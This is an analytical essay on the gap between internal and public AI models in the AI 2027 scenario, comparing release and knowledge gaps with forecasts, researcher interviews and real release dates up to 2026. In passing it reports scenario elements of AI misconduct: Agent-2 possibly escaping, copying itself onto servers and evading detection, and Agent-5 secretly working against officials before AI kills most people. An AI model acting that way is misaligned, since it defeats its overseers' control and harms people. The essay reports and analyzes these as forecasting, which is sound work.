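# The gap between internal and public AI models assumed in the AI 2027 scenario

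## What the scenario assumes about unreleased models and who knows of them

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It starts in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the best AI models in the world, as it uses each model to speed up research on the next. The models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and in October a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using it. The story has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending they keep using it, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they stop, build safer models and keep control.

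The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a November 2025 note on the *AI 2027* website, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across the board), and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

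For much of 2027 in the story, the public cannot use OpenBrain's best models, and most governments do not know what those models can do. The story contains at least four different gaps between internal and public AI, and how plausible this situation is depends on which gap one means.

### Four different gaps

- The *release gap* is the time between a company's first internal use of a model and the general release of a model at least as capable. General release means that any customer, paying or not, can use it. Access for a few chosen partners or officials does not count.
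- The *capability gap* is how much better the best internal model is than the best public one at a given moment.
- The *knowledge gap* is the time between a capability's existence inside the company and some outside group learning of it. Its length differs from group to group.
- The *understanding gap* is the difference between what a group has heard, or could try for itself, and what it believes AI can do.

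The release gap and the knowledge gap can easily occur separately. If a company briefed every legislator on the day a model finished training but didn't sell it for a year, there would be a long release gap and no knowledge gap. If it sold the model immediately to people who used it only to plan holidays, there would be no release gap, but those customers might never find out that the model can do research.

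The scenario measures the capability gap in AI research with the AI R&D progress multiplier. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), a multiplier of 3 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with help from post-2024 AI as it would in three weeks without it. The weeks include the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so very fast coding alone does not produce a very high multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that speeding up coding about a hundredfold would give a multiplier of only 5 or so. The multiplier also excludes progress from more computing power, which they believe is about half of total progress.

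### The timetable

The scenario's chapter headings give the month throughout 2027, but only the part of the year for earlier dates. In the race ending, headings from 2028 on give only the year. The release gaps below are the differences between these dates.

| Model | Internal use begins | General release of a model at least as capable | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 (Agent-1 itself) | 1 to 6 months |
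| Agent-2 | January 2027 | July 2027 (probably Agent-3-mini) | About 6 months |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Mid-2028 in the race ending, May 2028 in the slowdown ending | About 14 to 15 months (4 to the weaker Agent-3-mini) |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 in the race ending, May 2028 in the slowdown ending | About 8 to 9 months |
| Agent-5 (race ending only) | November 2027 | Mid-2028 (Agent-5 itself) | About 7 months |

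The gap for Agent-1 is vague because the dates are, but it is probably nearer the short end of the range. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a margin note that they expect real releases to be more frequent than the scenario's one every eight months, and that they left out smaller releases for brevity. More frequent releases would let the public catch up sooner.

OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, and the scenario does not compare it with Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain releases in July. In January, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best humans at research engineering (planning experiments and getting them to run), but it is worse than the average OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running. Agent-3-mini is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, which suggests it is at least as capable as Agent-2. Also in July, rival American companies release models that come close to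 what OpenBrain had in January. The public would therefore have had something near Agent-2 by July even without Agent-3-mini, so six months is a fair reading of the gap between OpenBrain having that level of capability and the public getting it.

The gap for Agent-3 lasts until mid-2028 in the race ending, when OpenBrain releases Agent-5, and until May 2028 in the other ending, when it releases a smaller but still superhuman version of a model called Safer-4. The release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027, four months after the gap opens in March, does not close it under the definition above, because Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3. The date for the race ending is open to doubt, because in December 2027 people in business, media and government can already choose from a range of small AIs that Agent-5 has designed. If any of those matched Agent-3, the gap would shrink to about nine months.

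The capability gap widens, narrows and then widens again during 2027. It is modest in January, when Agent-2 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 3, compared with 2 for the latest version of Agent-1. By June the internal multiplier is 10, while the public still has nothing from OpenBrain beyond the Agent-1 family. The release of Agent-3-mini then immediately closes much of the gap. Two months later Agent-4 widens it again, with a multiplier of about 50.

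### Why OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself

Until January 2027 OpenBrain sells what it builds, if a little late. With Agent-2 it stops, and Kokotajlo and colleagues offer four reasons.

OpenBrain's official reason for not releasing Agent-2 is danger. Its safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection. But AI 2027 puts both "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, and adds in parentheses that the company in fact wants to focus on its internal research. Notes in the margin give two more reasons. OpenBrain is still getting large returns from post-training, the later stage of training that builds skills on top of a model's general knowledge, so it sees no particular reason to release a product now. A delay of a few months between internal results and release is also common, partly because companies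 spend some of that time on red teaming, which means attacking their own model to find its weaknesses.

The ordinary delay could explain perhaps half of the six months, and it would apply even to a company with nothing to hide. Continued training is a weaker reason than it seems, because OpenBrain also kept training Agent-1 and still released a version of it.

The danger is real in the story, but OpenBrain's conduct makes it hard to accept as the deciding reason. Agent-1 could already give substantial help to terrorists designing a bioweapon, and OpenBrain released it after training it to refuse. In July 2027 the company lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini one week before launch. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, and the launch goes ahead. (The scenario does give OpenBrain an excuse: the model is very hard to trick into misbehaving, so terrorists can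 do little with it while it stays on the company's own servers.)

The remaining reason, that OpenBrain wants to concentrate on internal research, fits the rest of the plot best. It also explains why the public gets a "mini" model. Running a model for millions of customers takes computing power away from research, so OpenBrain designed Agent-3-mini to need little of it.

Although OpenBrain puts research first, it does release models in the scenario, nearly always because of competition. It releases Agent-1 once rival models match Agent-0, Agent-1-mini when the others seem to be catching up again, and Agent-3-mini in response to the rivals' launches of July 2027. The length of the release gap therefore depends heavily on OpenBrain's lead, which is 3 to 9 months in the scenario. A company that far ahead can hold back a model for half a year without losing much. The real lead was already smaller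 by the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts it at 0 to 2 months among the top American companies. While the lead stays that small, a long release gap has to depend on something else.

The government plays almost no part in OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 and does not order it. By May 2027, the President's advisers are worried about the economy, and the lack of a release gives them some time before any job losses.

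### Who knows what, and when

Full knowledge of Agent-2 stays within what the scenario calls a silo. On the company's side it contains 200 people:

- 140 from the team that makes the models more capable
- 25 from security, monitoring and control
- 15 from the teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities
- 10 alignment researchers, who try to give the models the right goals
- 10 executives

OpenBrain has roughly 3,000 employees in early 2026. If it has not shrunk since then, more than 90% of its employees are outside the silo.

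The other 50 members are officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing models. Several Chinese spies have also infiltrated the group.

Everyone else learns later, if at all. The table gives the knowledge gap for each group, as far as the text allows.

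| Group | Agent-2 (January 2027) | Agent-3 (March 2027) | Agent-4 (September 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President and his advisers | February: 1 month | By May: 2 months at most | By October: 1 month at most |
| China's leadership | At once, through spies | By August: 5 months at most | Learns of the plans by August, before the model exists |
| The British government | Still in the dark in May | August, with limited access: 5 months | October, through a leak: 1 month |
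| Congress, the EU and the public | No date in the text | July, in part, through Agent-3-mini: 4 months | October, through a leak: 1 month |

OpenBrain tells the White House early because it sees the executive branch as basically the only actor that could stop the company, and expects trouble if officials find out some other way. It also hopes for favors, such as less red tape, help with security and federal action to override state laws. Congress has less to offer and poses less of a threat. AI 2027 treats it as too slow and divided, or too deferential to the President, and in any case too poorly informed to intervene.

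In AI 2027, the President and a few dozen people in five parts of the executive branch hear of each new model within weeks, while Congress, most federal employees and America's allies lag behind the AI companies. Testing the scenario on this point requires knowing which officials were told, because evidence that a company briefed the White House and evidence that it told Congress nothing would both fit the scenario.

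In *AI 2027*, secrecy about OpenBrain's internal models works well against allies and voters but badly against China, the rival the government most wants to keep out. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI institute before deployment, but it then defined deployment as external deployment only, so the agreement doesn't cover models used only internally. The EU is also behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. China has no such agreement, but it has spies inside the silo from the start, steals Agent-2 in February, and learns of the plans for Agent-4 before the American public knows the model exists.

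The public learns about Agent-4 after only a month because a whistleblower gives an internal memo to the *New York Times*. The scenario describes no plan by OpenBrain to tell the public.

In May 2027 of the scenario, academics, politicians, government employees and the media still underestimate the pace of AI progress. AI 2027 gives two reasons: "very few have access to the newest capabilities out of OpenBrain", and "it sounds like science fiction". Earlier release or better briefings would address the lack of access, but they would not obviously address the disbelief, because people can know about a model without grasping what it means.

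People in the scenario can know about a model, or even use it, without understanding it. The White House is the best example. Its officials have had briefings since February, yet in August they still find superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) hard to take seriously, and by October the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised them. Anyone can try Agent-3-mini, but the public still cannot agree on what is happening, and skeptics list the things it fails to do. In the race ending, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day by December 2027, and they have no idea that it is working against them.

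### Which years the assumption covers

The long release gaps all begin in January 2027 or later. In 2025 and 2026, the scenario has the public a few months behind at most. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement, used a lower figure to infer what companies had internally from data on public models. It estimated the gap between internal and external deployment in spring 2025 at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to 6 months. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 for six months, which is at the top of that range.

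Kokotajlo and colleagues seem to allow for somewhat longer gaps in particular cases. They guess that OpenAI had an earlier version of o1, its first reasoning model, a few months before the launch in December 2024, and that this version was already about as good as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. But a gap of a few months is still much shorter than the 14 or 15 months the public waits in the scenario for a model as good as Agent-3.

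AI 2027 complicates this picture in a note that places "the beginning of a gap" between internal and public capabilities in early 2026. Safety researchers have long worried that companies would secretly automate AI research faster than humans could follow. OpenBrain instead cites its models' dangerous skill at AI research as a reason not to inform the public. But it releases Agent-1 in the same chapter, so the gap can hardly be a long delay before release. It seems to be partly a small difference in capability, since the internal copy of Agent-1 keeps improving, and partly a difference in understanding, because the models are best at AI research and most people have no occasion to watch them do it.

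This limits what evidence from 2024 to 2026 can show. If companies released their best models within weeks in 2024 and 2025, that is consistent with the scenario. If a company held back a strong model for many months in 2026, it did so earlier than companies do in the scenario, and the case is better evidence about whether the scenario has the motives right than about its dates. Neither finding settles how a company would behave with a model that triples the speed of its own research, which OpenBrain does not have until January 2027 in the scenario.

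The scenario's assumption about secrecy should be tied to a model's capability more than to a date. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75%. A real counterpart to Agent-2 may therefore not arrive in the month the scenario gives, but the assumption should apply whenever it does.

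AI 2027 is also much less certain about this part of its forecast than about the earlier part. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and AI 2027 says progress from a model that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it describes. All the long release gaps fall in that later period.

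## The two main views: a long and growing gap, or one kept short by competition

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stops selling its best models once they can do much of its research. No real company had such a model when the scenario came out, so the argument over whether one would do this has mostly been about incentives. Some people expect a company in OpenBrain's position to keep the model to itself, because it would be worth more used internally than sold. Others expect the company to sell it within weeks or a few months, because it needs the money and a rival will soon offer something as good.

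AI researchers disagree about this too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. That figure may combine the "internal" and mixed answers, though those total 16.

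The reasons participants gave are more useful than these counts, which are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and recruited some of the 25 participants because of their publications on AI that improves itself.

### Why the gap might be long and get longer

Kokotajlo gave his reasons in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that 3 to 9 months typically pass between the moment a frontier capability first exists and its announcement to the public. He predicts that the leaders of a project that reaches AGI will try to keep it secret for longer than that, while using it to build even more powerful systems. His guess is about the knowledge gap, not the release gap. (OpenBrain's lead over its rivals in the scenario is also 3 to 9 months, but that is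 a different quantity.)

Kokotajlo's guess looks much higher than the 1.2 months between internal and external deployment that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated for the same spring. Different starting points probably explain some of the difference. Lifland and Jurkovic count from internal deployment, while Kokotajlo counts from the capability's first appearance, which could be an early result from a model still in training. If both counted from the same moment, Kokotajlo's figure should be the smaller one, because companies usually announce a model no later than they release it. Kokotajlo may also give more weight to the slow cases.

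He predicts longer secrecy mainly because of what he expects leaders to fear. Publicity could cause a backlash and general chaos, and it could make competitors race harder to catch up. Privately, leaders might also fear being shut down or slowed, and they will have enemies at home and abroad whom they would rather not inform.

Kokotajlo also thinks the secret will be easier to keep than earlier ones in the industry. He compares it to Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google designed for China, and Maven, Google's work for the Pentagon on drone footage, both of which leaked. He expects companies to improve their security and divide their staff into silos. A company with AGI would also need fewer humans to do its research, so fewer people could leak the secret, and the company could monitor everything the AIs wrote.

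Kokotajlo expects real companies to tell the White House, as OpenBrain does. He argues that even leaders with the worst intentions would want to tell the President. If they didn't, and someone from the project blew the whistle, the President might become alarmed and close the project. If they had already told him, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo compares an American AGI project to the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, in part because they feared Congress would cut their funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project in much the same way, whether or not the American public does. He also notes that some of the physicists worried that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and that they did some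 calculations, argued briefly and decided it was safe. He is sure that a similarly small group will have similar arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent for who might find out about a secret AI project, but not for how long a company can keep a model off the market. The project had a wartime budget, nothing to sell, and no American competitor about to reveal its own bomb. A company that withholds its best product has to explain to investors where next year's funding will come from.

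Kokotajlo no longer shares one of the fears on his list, that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. If company leaders come to agree with him, they will have one less reason for secrecy. They may not agree, since they have more to lose than he does if he is wrong. He also says his whole prediction could fail because training AGI might be inherently hard to conceal, for instance if the model had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. He doubts that this will be necessary but would be glad to be wrong.

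Leaders would not need to be afraid of anything to withhold their models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reach a similar forecast from ordinary business incentives. Their report comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labor an AI company has.
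2. A model that can do their job could take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.
3. Those researchers would build better models, which would do better research, so a company that starts ahead would pull further ahead.
4. The revenue from selling access to the model would look small by comparison, and selling access would give competitors the same researchers.

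A company that accepts all four steps has little reason to sell its best model before it has won. It may also stop publishing information about its progress, because that information also helps competitors.

Several researchers told Field and colleagues that scarce computing power also gives companies a reason to keep their best models internal, as it does for OpenBrain. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of AI researchers who earn $1,000,000. A customer would then have to pay more than ten times the cost of the computing for the company to gain more by selling it than by using it for research. Another participant pointed out that rivals can distill any publicly available model, which means training a cheaper model on its output. That participant expected companies to keep the strong model private and sell a version they had distilled themselves, which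 is roughly what OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, make the same case to a national security audience. They ask why a company would give competitors tools that could speed up their research, and they expect the incentive to withhold such tools to grow as models approach human performance on technical work. They think the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen, and that companies may never release some important systems. They also see benefits in withholding models. Companies use the time for safety testing, and cybersecurity firms could use an unreleased model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use a public one.

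In 2025 there was very little evidence that any company was already withholding a model for these reasons. Stix and colleagues say they found only limited public information, and most of their examples point to other motives. OpenAI spent the months before GPT-4's release on safety research and testing. It also held back Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, a decision Stix and colleagues attribute to caution. Meta's TestGen-LLM writes tests for the code behind Facebook and Instagram. Delaney and Acharya mention a coding assistant that only Google's engineers can use, but Google trained it on proprietary data, which is reason enough not to sell it. None of these examples shows a company withholding a model because it was good at AI research.

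The argument that "winner takes all" dynamics lead companies to withhold models is also weaker than Stix and colleagues suggest. They take the phrase from the *International AI Safety Report*, where it describes a market in which models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so the leader can serve huge numbers of users at little extra cost and capture the market quickly. But a company captures a market by selling to it. Withholding a model would give the company an advantage only if the model sped up AI development, and the advantage would depend on the size of the speed-up.

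One company they mention, Safe Superintelligence, does fit their forecast. The startup says its first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it will presumably keep every earlier model internal. Investors will sometimes fund an AI company with nothing to sell, then, but this isn't evidence that a company with paying customers would stop serving them its best models.

By 2026 there was better evidence that the companies intend to automate their research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) restates the incentive argument and cites two chief executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role" in designing its successor, and Sam Altman of OpenAI set the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. But a company could use a model to automate its research and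 still sell that model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the leading company will have growing reasons to keep its models internal, because releasing them will become more burdensome and less rewarding. Before a release, the company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and press officers. It also has to train the model on things customers want, such as designing slides, which a model that only does AI research doesn't need. All of this slows the research down. Patel also expects AI to start automating some white-collar jobs from end to end in a year or two. If each release then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that releases will provoke government intervention, a risk that is lower if they only use the models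 for internal research. The company would also make far more money in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of what it has now.

Patel may overestimate some of these burdens. A model that can do most of an engineer's work can also write filters and interfaces, so that part of a release should become cheaper just as the models become more valuable. Automation would help less with the political burden of a release.

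### Why competition might keep it short

AI companies need a great deal of money, and a withheld model earns nothing from customers. This was the most common argument for public release in the interviews by Field and colleagues, appearing in 10 transcripts. The most common argument for withholding, protecting a competitive advantage, appears in 12. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chances of secrecy and said, "Holding a model back is expensive." In this view, many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue.

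A company that holds back its best models also risks losing customers to rivals. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, on average. A company that stopped improving its public product would therefore have about four months before customers could download something just as good, and less than that before another company's closed model overtook it.

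That figure partly depends on the leading companies continuing to release, though, because developers of open-weight models probably rely a good deal on distilling the closed ones. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, the followers couldn't learn from them, and the four-month lag might become much longer. Closed rivals with large research teams of their own would be less affected, so they are the more reliable source of pressure.

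Customers also know things that AI companies don't. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that companies have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because outsiders have far more expertise in every field other than AI. A drug company, for example, might get more out of a model than the developer would by trying to discover drugs itself. This is a good argument against keeping everything in-house, but it is weakest for AI research, where the developer is the expert.

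Some people doubt that a company could keep a secret this large. Employees change jobs and like to boast, spies get in, and companies tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. The data centers are also visible from space. These reasons aren't decisive, because a data center looks the same from above whether its chips serve customers or run experiments, and a rumor that some company has an astonishing model is easy to dismiss as hype. Leaks may still tell competitors enough to act on long before they convince the public. The government could also step in, which would be a stronger check. This possibility comes up in seven transcripts, and one participant imagined an FBI raid.

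The pressure to sell will vary between companies. Some participants pointed out that a laboratory inside a large technology company can rely on the parent's other income, while a company that depends on selling access to its models has less freedom to withhold them. By this argument, Google could be more secretive than Anthropic or OpenAI.

But even strong competition only forces a company to sell a model about as good as its rivals' models, not to release its best one. A company that is two months ahead can keep two months of progress to itself and still have the best product on the market. Competition therefore limits the capability gap to roughly the size of the company's lead, and real leads in late 2025 were shorter than OpenBrain's.

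Competition stops limiting the gap if the leading companies all hold back at once, because then none of them loses sales to a rival's better model. This could happen without an agreement, through a shared worry about safety or a request from the government. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. If that is right, competition between them has not kept the gap small.

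### Shlegeris's estimate, and when the trend might reverse

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, accepts much of both arguments and thinks they apply at different times. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he estimates that hearing all the private information that employees at a leading AI company normally hear would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know in about 2.5 months. The company employees he has asked tend to give similar answers.

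Shlegeris's figure measures how far behind he is on information that helps him make AI go well, not how long companies hold back their models. He thinks the most valuable information is how companies train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do. Advance knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and technical secrets about algorithms have mattered least. He could therefore be 2.5 months behind on the things he cares about most even if a company released every model on the day it finished training. He also hears a lot of gossip and talks to company staff all the time, so someone who relied on newspapers would be further behind than he is.

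He thinks the gap in the models themselves has shrunk. OpenAI kept GPT-4 and o1 to itself for many months, but companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing, which he attributes to competition. He expects the employees' advantage to keep shrinking for a while.

He thinks this could reverse if one company pulls ahead, for example because its AIs are speeding up its research. A company confident of a solid lead has less reason to release anything, so the gap between its public products and its internal models could grow. There might also be less gossip, and two months of missing information would leave out much more if progress were faster. He worries that AI companies may be most secretive when information matters most, though he allows that new laws or demands from employees could make them more open.

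Shlegeris wrote this after Anthropic had said it did not plan to release its Mythos model, a case he addresses in a note. Anthropic published its evaluation results a month after it began using Mythos internally, so outside researchers had some idea of what the model could do even though they could not use it. The knowledge gap was therefore about a month, at least for the abilities Anthropic had tested and described, while the release gap was still open.

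His account has an advantage over the simpler forecasts on each side because one can check whether its condition has been met, and by late 2026 part of it had been. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

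METR's report weakens one of the better reasons for doubting the incentive argument. In 2025 it was reasonable to think that coding assistants did little for research, so a company would give up little by selling them. The report makes that view much harder to maintain.

But Shlegeris's reversal depends on one company gaining more from the speed-up than its rivals do. If research doubles in speed at every top company, none of them gains on the others, and the pressure to sell is unchanged.

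### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree less about how long gaps have been than their numbers suggest, because the numbers measure different things. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on giving outside safety researchers the same models that company employees have, forecasts that public models will probably be 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones. Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, uses METR's data on Anthropic to calculate the difference between the company's best internal and best public models for each day from late February to late September 2026.

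| Estimate by | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Time from internal to external deployment, spring 2025 | 1.2 months |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | Time from a capability's first existence to its announcement | 3 to 9 months |
| Shlegeris | Value of an employee's private information, as months of foresight | 2.5 months |
| *Model access for third parties* | Expected lag of public models behind the best internal ones | 3 to 6 months |
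| Brinton | Average capability gap at Anthropic, February to September 2026 | About 5 index points |

Brinton's 5 points would be roughly two and a half months of progress if a point means about the same as on Epoch AI's index, where the four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points. That conversion is rough, and its match with Shlegeris's number is a coincidence. Brinton's data also count each internal model only from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had access. In the scenario, most of the important things happen during that earlier period.

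The disagreement about why companies withhold models matters more for predicting what they will do next. A company protecting its research lead can be expected to withhold more as its models get better at research, while one concerned about safety can be expected to release a model once the safeguards work, though that could take a long time if the safeguards keep falling behind. Outsiders can't always tell these motives apart, as with OpenBrain.

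There are signs of both motives in late 2026. Mills cites more than two dozen sources who describe a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The concern they describe is that nobody knows how to make the models safe enough. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was withholding facts about its research rather than a model, but fear of helping rivals is the motive that both Kokotajlo and Stix et al. predicted. A company's use of a model that it calls too dangerous to release would be a better test of motive. If it keeps using the model to build the next one at full speed, safety is at best part of its reason for withholding the model.

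People can sound further apart than they are about who will be told of internal models. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and from customers, but not necessarily from the government, and Kokotajlo also expects the White House to know. The disagreement is about whether everyone else will find out through the usual leaks. Kokotajlo is thinking of a few dozen people in a silo with AIs doing most of the work, while people who expect secrets to get out are thinking of companies as they were in 2025, with thousands of employees who have friends at other companies.

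The last disagreement is over whether OpenBrain needs secrecy to move as fast as it does. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available *exclusively* to the company that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and applies the term to any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not the public can use it too. The broader definition is more useful here, because releasing a model does not make it worse at research. OpenBrain could have released Agent-2 in January 2027 and still used it to speed up its own work. Serving customers would have used some of its computing power, and its rivals would have had the same help, so its lead would probably have shrunk. But the field as a whole might have moved faster.

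Someone can therefore expect quick releases and still expect the public to fall far behind. Suppose the public always gets a model four months late. At the normal pace of research, it is four months of progress behind. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 10 times faster than normal, and Kokotajlo and Lifland believe algorithms account for about half of overall progress. If the other half continues at its usual pace, overall progress is about 5.5 times faster than normal, and a four-month delay leaves the public about 22 months of ordinary progress behind. Patel also points out that the same delay leaves the public further behind when research is faster, then argues that the delay itself will grow. *Model access for third parties* gives a more extreme forecast, in which the advantage insiders get from their better models could rise from 2x to 60x with a lag of only 3 to 6 months.

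## How long the best models stayed unreleased, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI held back o1, its first reasoning model, for nine days, ten months or thirteen months, depending on which dates one uses. METR received an early version, o1-preview, on 3 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI released it to the public. The work behind it already existed in November 2023 under the name Q*, as Buck Shlegeris points out. That was ten months before the release of o1-preview and thirteen months before OpenAI launched the full o1 in December 2024.

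The METR date comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which lists when outside testers got access to new models. An AI compiled the list from public documents and miclchen checked some of the entries, so it is more convenient than authoritative.

Measurements of how long a model stayed unreleased can start when pretraining ends (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text), when researchers get a first working result, or when staff begin using the model for their own work. They can end at the announcement, at a restricted release to chosen partners, or at general release. That gives nine possible figures for a single model, and people who quote one often don't say which start and end points they used.

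The release gaps in *AI 2027*, including Agent-2's six months, start when the company begins using a model internally. The gap usually cited for GPT-4, the best-known real example, starts earlier, at the end of pretraining. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 release, so around August 2022. A model fresh from pretraining isn't much of a research assistant, so OpenAI's staff may have had a useful GPT-4 for much less than seven months. Comparing GPT-4's seven months with Agent-2's six therefore makes the real gap look longer than it was.

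For o3, the successor to o1, it matters more whether the gap is measured to the announcement or to the release. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. The release gap was therefore at least four months, but the gap in public knowledge mostly closed with the announcement.

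### One model followed through all its dates

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented because Anthropic gave its dates in the system card, the testing report it publishes with each major model. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, then released an early version internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The knowledge gap for the general public was six weeks, a little longer than the one month Shlegeris gives.

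Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. On 9 June it released Fable 5, its first model of that class for everyone, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This was 105 days, or about three and a half months, after internal use began. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the new models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. If the three-day release doesn't count, the gap was about four months.

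Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Mythos 5, a model with more restricted access that, according to Anthropic, modestly exceeds Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs classifiers that look for certain topics and block the request or pass it to a weaker model. These topics include cybersecurity, biology and "accelerating frontier AI development", which covers work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips.

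The public caught up with Mythos Preview in June for most purposes, but only partly for AI research, the use that matters most in *AI 2027*. A customer who wanted help building a frontier model still got a weaker model's answer or none at all, while Anthropic's staff could use the stronger model. Anthropic describes these classifiers as narrow and expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI research. The public could therefore still use the model as a research assistant, except for some of the tasks where a rival company would most want help.

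### The dates

The table gives the earliest date each model is known to have existed inside its company, whatever its stage of development. The main source for GPT-5.6 is AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about late June 2026 on the AI Futures Project's informal blog. The government had already restricted the model by then. The date for GPT-6 Astra is from Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Model 2 is an unreleased Anthropic model that the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cover that report.

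| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Announcement | General release | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2023 | Shlegeris; miclchen |
| o1 | November 2023 (as Q*) | September 2024 | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | Shlegeris; miclchen |
| o3 | Unknown | December 2024 | April 2025 | America First Policy Institute |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Unknown | By August 2025 | Unknown; still months away in August 2025 | Delaney and Acharya |
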